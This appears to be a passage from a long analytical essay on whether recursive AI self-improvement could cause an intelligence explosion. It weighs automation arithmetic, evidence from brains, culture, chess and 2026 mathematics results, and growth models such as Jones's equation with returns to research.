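Each additional automated task raises the speed by more than the one before. Going from 50 automated tasks to 51 raises it from 2 to 2.04 times the original, going from 90 to 91 raises it from 10 to 11.1, and going from 98 to 99 raises it from 50 to 100. Each step removes one day's work, but a day is a larger share of the total when few are left. The 22 researchers' idea of an explosion is that years of progress take months. Three years of progress in three months, for example, is a twelvefold speed-up, which would require automating about 92% of the tasks.

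The human level may look like a tipping point because human-level AI can, by definition, do all the tasks. That puts it at the end of the curve, where speed rises almost vertically as the last tasks are automated. But the speed becomes infinite only if machines take no time. If they are 100 times as fast as people, full automation makes the work 100 times as fast, and automating the final 1% of tasks only doubles the speed.

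The formula is the same as the one for the total number of ideas in Turing's comparison, so the two are easy to confuse. In Turing's comparison, k is the number of new ideas each idea produces, and the process sustains itself if k is greater than 1. The f in the automation formula is a share of tasks, so it cannot exceed 100%. The automation formula also contains no feedback, and would apply equally to a bakery that automated kneading, shaping and finally baking, where making bread faster does not lead to better ovens.

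Real values of f are still well below the steep part of the curve. According to 정, the share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If those tasks would have taken people as long as the other tasks, and AI did them instantly, the speed-up would have risen from a factor of 1.01 to 1.35. The true effect could be smaller, since the tasks that AI can finish alone are probably shorter than average, or larger, since AI also helps people with many of the remaining tasks.

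Supervision takes time too. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta and one of the 22 authors, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people could no longer monitor the work of AI agents without help from AI. If checking each automated task takes a person 5% of the time the task used to take, automating every task speeds up the work by a factor of 20 at most. A larger speed-up would require automating the checking or giving it up.

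Full automation also doesn't guarantee that the loop sustains itself. Suppose machines do all the research in two laboratories. In both, the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement doubles the speed of later research. In the first laboratory, each improvement requires one and a half times as much work as the last, so the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. This laboratory is above a tipping point, and its progress keeps accelerating. In the other, each improvement requires three times as much work as the last, so the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows.

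Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also treats acceleration after full automation as a separate question. Based on evidence about diminishing returns, it concludes that progress would more likely than not accelerate if AI improved only software. If that is wrong, AI could still improve chip technology as well, or also take over chip production, and the larger feedback loop might be strong enough to accelerate progress. A system could then pass the tipping point without becoming more intelligent, because people had put it in charge of making chips. On this account, the tipping point depends on how much of the process machines control as well as on how capable they are.

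An observer would have trouble telling early on whether the self-improvement loop could sustain itself. A laboratory that went from 90% to 99% automation would become up to ten times as fast, and its staff would see much the same acceleration, month after month, in either case. The difference would show only after the last tasks had been automated, when automation could add no more speed and any further acceleration had to come from the improvements themselves.

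## What do brains, human history and past AI milestones show about a threshold?

No one has yet seen a fully human-level machine design its successors, so both sides argue from older cases in which brains, societies or machines reached the human level. In those cases, a small improvement to a mind might have caused a large jump in ability, or it might have carried the mind past a tipping point where it became able to improve itself. Evidence of a jump is not enough to show a tipping point, because a mind can gain a great deal of ability without becoming able to improve itself.

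### Human and chimpanzee brains

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago. The human brain is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and most of the growth happened in the last two million years or so. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion for the chimpanzee.

Humans share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, but only humans have built rockets and walked on the Moon. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky infers from this comparison that modest changes to a brain can bring enormous gains. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the reply.

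Yudkowsky also argues from population genetics. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge the brain only until the benefit of a little more tissue no longer outweighs the energy it uses. That balance point kept moving upwards in human ancestors for millions of years. He concludes that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving. This is reasonable, but the balance point would also have moved if food had become easier to get, for example through hunting and cooking. And the benefit in this argument is the number of surviving descendants, which is a poor guide to how well a mind could design a better one.

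If people had crossed a threshold in the brain's design, we might expect to find some new component that other primates lack. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found little sign of one at the level of cell numbers. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that the human brain has about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have. She called it a scaled-up primate brain. (Primates pack neurons efficiently. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh more than 30 kilograms.)

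This finding supports Walsh's view that human brains are nothing special, but it also supports Yudkowsky's argument. If scaling up an ordinary brain design produced scientists, scaling up an ordinary AI design might produce something far more capable than they are. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, so where neurons are and how they connect must matter too.

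### How much of the gap is culture

Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. Most of the growth in human power therefore came long after the brain had reached its present size. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes this growth to cumulative culture, the knowledge that people learn from one another, improve slightly and pass on. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition of 1860–61, whose members starved in the Australian interior while eating a local plant that the Aboriginal inhabitants knew how to prepare safely. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, similarly tie human achievement to large communities of knowledge and especially to written language.

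An experiment by Herrmann and colleagues (2007) supports this view. They gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but far better on tests of social skills such as learning a solution by watching someone. Chimpanzees certainly reason, and in ThePrint the psychologist Alison Gopnik discusses recent evidence of this from a sanctuary in Uganda. She also criticizes AI researchers for treating intelligence as a substance that creatures have in varying amounts.

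Culture can have the kind of tipping point at issue here, where a slight improvement in ability turns decline into growth. Suppose each generation adds 5% to what its group knows and forgets 6%, so knowledge shrinks by 1% a generation. If the group gets slightly better at teaching and forgets only 4%, knowledge instead grows by 1% a generation, or by a factor of about 20,000 over a thousand generations. A very small difference in minds would then separate a species with almost no culture from one with cities. But a thousand human generations last about 25,000 years, so nobody at the time would have noticed an explosion.

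Yudkowsky could reply that chimpanzees raised in human homes do not become engineers, so the brain must have changed before culture could accumulate. That is true, and it makes the two explanations partly compatible, but they still have different implications for machines. If most of the gap came from better brains, a machine with a somewhat better "brain" than ours might be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. If most of it came from culture, language models have already got much of that benefit from training on human text and can't get it again. But they may be much better at passing on what they learn. Yudkowsky points out that a program can be copied along with everything it has learned, whereas every newborn person has to start from nothing.

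Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives another reason for caution in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build technology, so simple changes could have made them much better at both. Evolution did not favor those changes until they happened to help with survival. Humans have a much smaller advantage at the things chimpanzees evolved to do. Unlike evolution, AI developers try to make every model useful, so they should find the simple improvements early, and progress should be smoother than it was in human evolution.

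This is persuasive for abilities that developers aim at directly, but less so for mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026), an analysis of recent AI results, describes the models' skill at mathematics as largely a side effect of spending that companies justify by coding and other valuable work. An ability that develops as a side effect could still appear suddenly.

### A century of rising test scores

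People have also become better at intelligence tests, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined studies from 31 countries and estimated that scores rose by an average of 2.8 IQ points a decade between 1909 and 2013, or about 29 points in all.

Rising intelligence test scores could, in principle, feed a self-improving loop in which more capable people build better schools and hospitals, which in turn help raise more capable children. If that loop were above a tipping point, scores should have risen faster and faster. Instead, the gains slowed, and in several rich countries they reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell. The same pattern appeared between brothers within families, which points to a changing environment rather than changes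 in which families had more children. In the United States, Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) found that scores fell between 2006 and 2018 on several kinds of reasoning but rose on mentally rotating shapes.

The Flynn effect is good evidence that this loop fades out, but weak evidence about machines, because better nutrition and schooling can only bring a brain closer to what its design allows. Nobody in the twentieth century could change that design, and each turn of the loop took a generation.

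### Chollet and Yudkowsky on genius and civilization

Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* argues that gifted individuals and civilization as a whole are natural tests of the idea, and that neither shows an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky replied to the essay almost paragraph by paragraph.

Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that nearly all of those problems are patternless, whereas the real world has patterns that a method can learn. One example is Laplace's rule of succession for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

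(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next flip is heads. It doesn't help predict a fair coin, but it does well on coins with any bias, and a person who can also spot alternating heads and tails does well on even more sequences. This answer is sound because the theorem rules out a method that is best at every imaginable task, and AI research doesn't require one.

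According to Chollet, a brain is also useless without the right body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up without human contact never acquire normal human abilities. Yudkowsky replies that human children have always grown up among people, so evolution never selected for brains that could manage without them. He argues that this doesn't show that a designer couldn't build one. He accepts that any mind needs some experience, but argues that this doesn't show it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and surpassed all human players in three days. But Go, like Hex, is an easy case, because the computer can generate all the experience itself.

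Chollet writes that if the brain determined what a person could achieve, people with extreme IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?", and argues that even these people had ordinary human brains with minor variations. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Sexual reproduction also keeps people similar by making complex abilities nearly universal. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour it strongly.

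Yudkowsky is right that the limits of human variation do not tell us the limits of minds. For the same reason, human geniuses are not much help to people who believe in an intelligence explosion either. Chalmers cited Turing as evidence that a small difference in talent can have a large effect, while Chollet looked at similar people and saw small effects. Neither could observe a mind redesigning itself, which matters most for the self-improvement loop, because even von Neumann had no way to do this to his own brain. A person could be far above the level of intelligence needed to improve a mind and still lack one they could modify.

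Chollet's argument about civilization is harder to answer. He writes that civilization, with its books, computers and science, is what really solves problems, and that it has been improving itself at a roughly linear pace for thousands of years. He says no single AI will be able to build a better AI, "no more than any of us can". Yudkowsky points to an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together, which shows that a large group does not always think better than one person. But the game is a poor model of science, because scientists can divide up the work instead of all choosing a single move.

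Yudkowsky replies that world economic output refutes the claim that self-improving systems grow only linearly. The economy has grown exponentially for a long time, and the growth rate itself has risen considerably over a few thousand years. So Chollet is wrong that bottlenecks always prevent exponential growth. His narrower claim that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950 holds up better, and Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has looked linear. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow a single machine. He could be right, but he gives no evidence for this in his reply, and science might also have slowed because the remaining discoveries are harder.

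They also disagree about whether human brains hold AI research back. Chollet says they were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that making researchers' minds a thousand times faster might speed up progress fifty times, even if experiments lagged behind. That would require only about 2% of the work to be waiting that nobody can shorten. Chollet's position requires that share to be close to 100%, which is much less plausible, but a share of 50% would limit the speed-up to a factor of two.

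### How long machines took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky has long argued that the distance from the least intelligent person to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. If so, a steadily improving machine should pass through the human range very quickly. The research group AI Impacts collected cases to test this prediction.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program had an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a beginner. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating before or since. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found a similarly slow crossing. The draughts and quiz-show figures below come from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, and the figure for ImageNet, an image-recognition test, comes from an AI Impacts summary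 (2020).

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human (2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Above the best human (2017) | More than 30 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | Respectable amateur (1952) | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | About 40 years |
| *Jeopardy!* quiz | Weaker champion | Above the best champion (2011) | 2 to 3 years |
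| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The last two rows cover a much smaller part of the human range than the others. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range in *Jeopardy!* would have taken at least a decade.

The same history can look sudden or gradual depending on where it starts. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion in six months. That would have looked like a jump to someone who had followed only the professional matches, but it was the steep end of a long climb for anyone who had followed the programs since the 1980s.

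Chess ratings allow a more direct check, because if something changed at the human level, programs should have improved at a different rate after passing it. Programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the leading program of 1984 a rating of 1631, which implies a gain of about 58 points a year from then until 2006, the fastest of the three rates. The 1957 rating is poorly documented, and ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that progress accelerated when programs overtook the world champion.

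These cases count against the idea that the human range is always narrow. AI Impacts adds that differences in human ability are weak evidence about how hard it is to build a better mind. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not minds were easy to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work less well, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would improve it.

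### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Machines crossed the human range in mathematics far more quickly. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer "the tipping point", meaning that mathematicians began to take the models seriously. A year later, a model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude models to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

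FrontierMath Tier 4, a test maintained by Epoch AI, covers most of the same period. Each question typically condenses weeks of research by professors and postdoctoral researchers, and a computer can check the answer. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025, and Epoch had suggested that some questions might resist AI for decades. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had meanwhile corrected 12 of the original 50 questions and removed 7, so the two scores come from different versions of the test, but faults in 19 questions cannot account for such a large rise.

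Test scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, so even steady progress could produce a rise from 5% to 97.6% that looks like a sudden acceleration. We can tell from the scores when models reached the difficulty of Tier 4, but not whether they were improving faster then than before.

Open problems have the same property even more strongly. Binder ranked them by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. Among the top 300, people had historically solved about 1% a year.

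| Rank of problem | Share resolved per year, 1975–2025 | Share resolved per year since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 38% |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 62% |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 60% |

A famous math problem stays open only if it is too hard for the mathematicians who have tried it. A machine slightly weaker than those mathematicians will therefore solve almost none of these problems, while a slightly stronger one may solve many. The number of open problems it solves has to jump at about the human level, even if the machine's ability rises at a constant rate.

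The jump also happened because, once a model can do this kind of work, a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. Binder estimates that the computation for a successful solution cost about $110 on average, excluding a few outliers such as the Navier–Stokes problem, which cost $2.7 million. This is an example of the substitution reply to Walsh, since few people had been able to do the work before.

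On Binder's figures, the pace of mathematics changed by a factor of roughly 40 to 100 at the human level, but this doesn't show that AI itself began to improve faster. Checking that would require repeated tests of similar difficulty, and the available series are short. First Proof tests AI systems on research problems with human solutions of at most 12 pages. In its third round, in October 2026, the two leading systems solved nine and seven problems out of ten, each two more than in the previous round (First Proof, 2026). Results from two rounds can't show whether the rate of improvement changed.

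Tests that include the failures also suggest that the models are less far above the human level than their successes alone imply. The models can do in months what took mathematicians decades, but they still fail at most of the open problems people give them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 selected open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with up to $300 for each model to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares these with the roughly 4,000 problems that the company had posed to its model, which gives a success rate of about 9%, though OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved.

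Still, language models went from unreliable multiplication to the Riemann hypothesis in a few years, while chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion. That speed fits Yudkowsky's idea of a narrow human range better than the board games do. Higher spending could also explain it, since AI companies now spend vastly more on computing power than chess programmers ever could. Progress was also uneven across fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but scored 164 on the software version, behind a rival model's 167.

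### Why chess skill does not build better chess programs

Chess programs improve when programmers find better algorithms and engineers make faster chips. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that better algorithms account for 50% to 70% of the progress in computer chess and computing power for the rest. A program rated 3500 is no more able to write a better algorithm or design a faster chip than one rated 800. Its skill therefore doesn't help the people improving it, and no feedback loop speeds up progress when a program passes the world champion.

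Self-play is a partial exception. As AlphaGo Zero got stronger, it produced better games, and training on those games made it stronger still. But it could only play Go, and it could not change its learning method or the size of its network, both of which people had chosen.

Mathematics is closer to AI research than chess is, because some theorems lead to faster algorithms and the habits of a good mathematician help in designing experiments. Still, most of the mathematical results of 2026 will not help anyone train a model. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't make the next version of Claude more capable. A company that stopped improving its models could keep solving open problems for a while, but more slowly as the easier ones ran out.

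Unlike a chess program, an AI system that is skilled at AI research can do some of the work of building its successor. If a model finds a way to train its successor with half the computation, the company can use the computation it saves to train a larger successor or run more experiments. The successor can then help find further reductions.

Both Good and Walsh should therefore have expected the smooth crossing in chess. It is a problem for the view that machines change in some fundamental way when they reach the human level, whatever the task, but not for the view that progress accelerates only where machines do the research. AI Impacts likewise notes that its data on past crossing times are less informative if future progress comes from recursive self-improvement.

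## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 100 gains 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, with each gain half the size of the last. It can improve itself forever without reaching 200. Walsh uses an example of this kind to show that endless self-improvement may never more than double a system's intelligence. (The limit depends on the first gain, so a machine that began by gaining 100 points would approach 300.) He thinks most AI systems have followed a similar pattern, in which progress is easy at first and becomes very difficult later.

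The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described the opposite case in 1985. Ord simplifies it to the series that Yudkowsky later used. In this series, the researchers are programs, and computing speed doubles after two years, then after another year, then after another six months and so on, reaching infinity after four years.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked with a more detailed model. Let c be the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, with today's human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the amount spent each year on artificial scientists. Then:

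dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 · c

The first equation means that money buys more scientists when computing is cheaper. The second means that the price of computing falls at a percentage rate proportional to the number of scientists. The constant 0.1733 makes x double every four years when only the human community is working. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial scientists as there are human ones, and c goes to infinity in about four and a half years. If R is 0.1, this takes about 11 years, and if R is 0.01, a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

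Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and instead predicted at least hundredfold growth within the 11 years. His weakest assumption is that a scientist always adds the same percentage to computing power, however good computers already are. In Walsh's example, by contrast, good ideas run out quickly.

Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no limit, even though its terms approach zero. But it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. A machine that improved in this way would have no ceiling, but its progress would be too slow to count as an explosion. Whether gains shrink therefore matters less than how quickly they shrink compared with how quickly the machine gets better at finding new ones.

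### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The simplest model of a feedback loop makes the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = k · A^s

Here A is the level, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant and s is the feedback strength. If A rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about s%. The value of s determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before.

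| Feedback strength s | Type of growth | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 times as long |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | The same |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Half as long |

In this model, any s above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. When s is 2, for example, A is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is that date.

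Economists have often regarded this as a reason to reject such models. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes one argument that only exponential growth is plausible. If s is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date, and if s is below 1, it was zero at some past date. Sandberg replies that a model doesn't have to hold for all time. It can describe the present well and fail later, when something it leaves out becomes important.

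World population is a real example of hyperbolic growth. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. He argued that more people have more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which population would have become infinite by 2026. It is actually a little over eight billion, because growth slowed in the late twentieth century as people had fewer children.

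Both sides can use this example, because it shows that hyperbolic growth can describe a real process over a very long period and that the process can stop well before anything spectacular happens. The loop broke because richer societies no longer turned extra output into extra people. An AI company that wants more researchers can turn extra efficiency into extra copies of a program, as long as it has the computers to run them.

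### The Jones growth model

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that includes both the benefit of extra researchers and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Ord's notation, it is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the technology of a whole economy. In models of AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same capability takes half as much computation. The other symbols are:

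- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number raises the speed of progress by 52%.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size adds the same percentage to A every year. If β is 0.5, the yearly percentage falls by 29% each time A doubles.

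If L is fixed and β is above 0, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Jones attributed steady economic growth to a continuing rise in the number of researchers.

AI changes what determines L. Once programs can do the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the programs use it:

L = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

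dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the simple feedback model again, with a feedback strength of 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if and only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows percentage growth by a factor of 2^β.

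For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the difference is 0.1, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 93%, as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years in total, so efficiency goes to infinity in that time. If β is 0.7, the difference is −0.1, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last.

| λ − β | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about 1 million-fold) | 30 doublings (about 1 billion-fold) |
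|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 years | 11.2 years | 13.1 years |
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| −0.1 | 13.9 years | 41.8 years | 97.5 years |

These numbers assume that the first doubling takes a year. In the long run, the small change in β determines whether efficiency heads to infinity or its growth slows down. But it changes the time to the first thousandfold improvement by less than a factor of two, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. A loop that slows down can still make fast progress if it starts fast. With a first doubling of one month and a difference of −0.1, efficiency grows a thousandfold in 14 months.

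In these terms, Ord's version of Solomonoff's story has a λ of 1 and a β of 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff argued that λ could be higher for machines, because the parts of one large mind can share ideas much more fully than people can by talking. He thought two experts sharing one mind would achieve more than two sharing an office. If he was right, the loop could accelerate even if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fairly quickly.

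Papers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities, including, in some papers, a price. Ord uses it for the feedback strength, 1 + λ − β. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought use it for the return to research, which is λ/β in the Jones model. Both measures have a threshold of 1, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the feedback strength is 1.1 and the return to research is 1.2.

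### How much harder do ideas get?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 to less than one, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that having AI systems do the research won't eliminate the difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

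Computer chips are the most relevant example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued over that period only because the industry increased its research effort about 18-fold.

Bostrom's argument for hyperbolic growth assumes that a system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supported this assumption by supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Thorstad undermines that support by pointing out that the effort was far from constant.

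But the same figure damages the explosion argument much less than it seems to. Doubling every two years for 43 years gives about 21 doublings, or a three-million-fold improvement. If effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If the chip designers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would have provided twice as many designers for a job that had become 14% harder. In the Jones model, this is a return to research of about 5, far above the threshold.

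Thorstad is right that even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles, but the number of AI researchers compounds too. The pond analogy leaves out this growth, because catching fish doesn't add fishermen.

Chips also show why a high return to research may not be enough. Each new generation needs factories that cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so adding designers alone could not have sped up the whole process as much as it sped up the design work.

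Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out what happens if difficulty rises much faster. He starts from Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of intelligence growth equals optimization power (effort) divided by recalcitrance (difficulty). If both rise linearly with intelligence, their effects eventually cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. There is no explosion, even though the system works on itself with increasing skill.

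In Benthall's example, each doubling of intelligence eventually takes four times as much research as the one before, compared with 14% more for chips. He does not claim that difficulty rises this fast in reality. Walsh quotes a similar idea from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who called it the "complexity brake". Allen argued that as scientists understand a natural system better, they need more and more specialized knowledge to make further progress. If understanding intelligence is like this, β could be much higher for AI than it was for chips.

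### Estimates for AI software

Chips are only an analogy for the loop that many researchers now consider most likely to accelerate, in which AI systems improve software on existing computers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to measure the return to software research directly by comparing how fast software was improving in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers was growing. The return is 1 if efficiency doubles every time the field doubles in size, and 2 if it doubles twice.

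They found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort had grown, which puts the return above 1. In their model, AI systems that could do all the research would therefore keep accelerating progress, and might create far more capable successors within months without any extra computing power. They also argue that progress would be much faster even before this acceleration, because a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

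These estimates are the best support for the loop available in early 2025, but they use the number of researchers to measure research effort. AI researchers also had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. As an invented example, suppose efficiency grows by 50% a year and the number of researchers by 30%. Dividing the first growth rate by the second (using logarithms) gives a return of about 1.5. Now suppose that computing power for research quadruples each year and counts for half of the research effort. Effort then grows much faster than the number of researchers, and the return falls to about 0.5. In a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips, only the labour half of the effort can grow, which reduces the effective return to about 0.25. The conclusion therefore depends on how much of the past progress came from computing power.

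The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Estimates of feedback strength made in 2026 can use evidence from laboratories where AI systems do part of the work.

### Thorstad's case against proportionality

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in step with intelligence, by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this evidence concerns a single moment at the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet found the easy ideas. Critics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also objects that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Presumably, some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

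Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that produce it. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, and few people would say they have. He cites a 2022 study in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly linear improvements in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it can grow exponentially only if hardware grows faster than exponentially.

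Whether growth is "linear" depends on the scale chosen, as the example of the chess player's rating and odds showed, so the study alone cannot establish how fast intelligence grew. Thorstad replies that anyone who prefers a scale on which computers have become millions of times more intelligent must explain why the next millionfold increase should bring the enormous powers that believers in a singularity expect, when the last one didn't.

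This challenge is hard to meet for someone who argues from intelligence, but the Jones model avoids it. The model assumes that a laboratory can run twice as many researchers when its programs become twice as efficient, which is true almost by definition. It does not require a chip with twice as many transistors to be twice as intelligent. Thorstad's point then becomes a claim about λ, the benefit of having more researchers. If a million copies of a researcher were only slightly more useful than a thousand, λ would be close to zero, and even a small β would stop the acceleration.

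Other academics have replied to Thorstad by defending a more modest claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote, distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends the strong version, using evidence of fast progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model of when such growth occurs. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety.

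Ord gives a simple case of large changes without acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no further effect, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. The growth curve would keep the same shape but be compressed in time. Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration do not apply to a single speed-up, although bottlenecks might still prevent one.

### More researchers on the same computers

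AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if a laboratory had a million automated researchers but a fixed number of chips, most of the researchers might be left waiting. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by planning better experiments or running smaller ones. If σ is zero, labour and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, just as extra bus drivers are useful only if there are extra buses.

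Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added this to the growth model. They replaced L in the Jones equation with total research effort F, which combines computing power for research, K, with labour, L:

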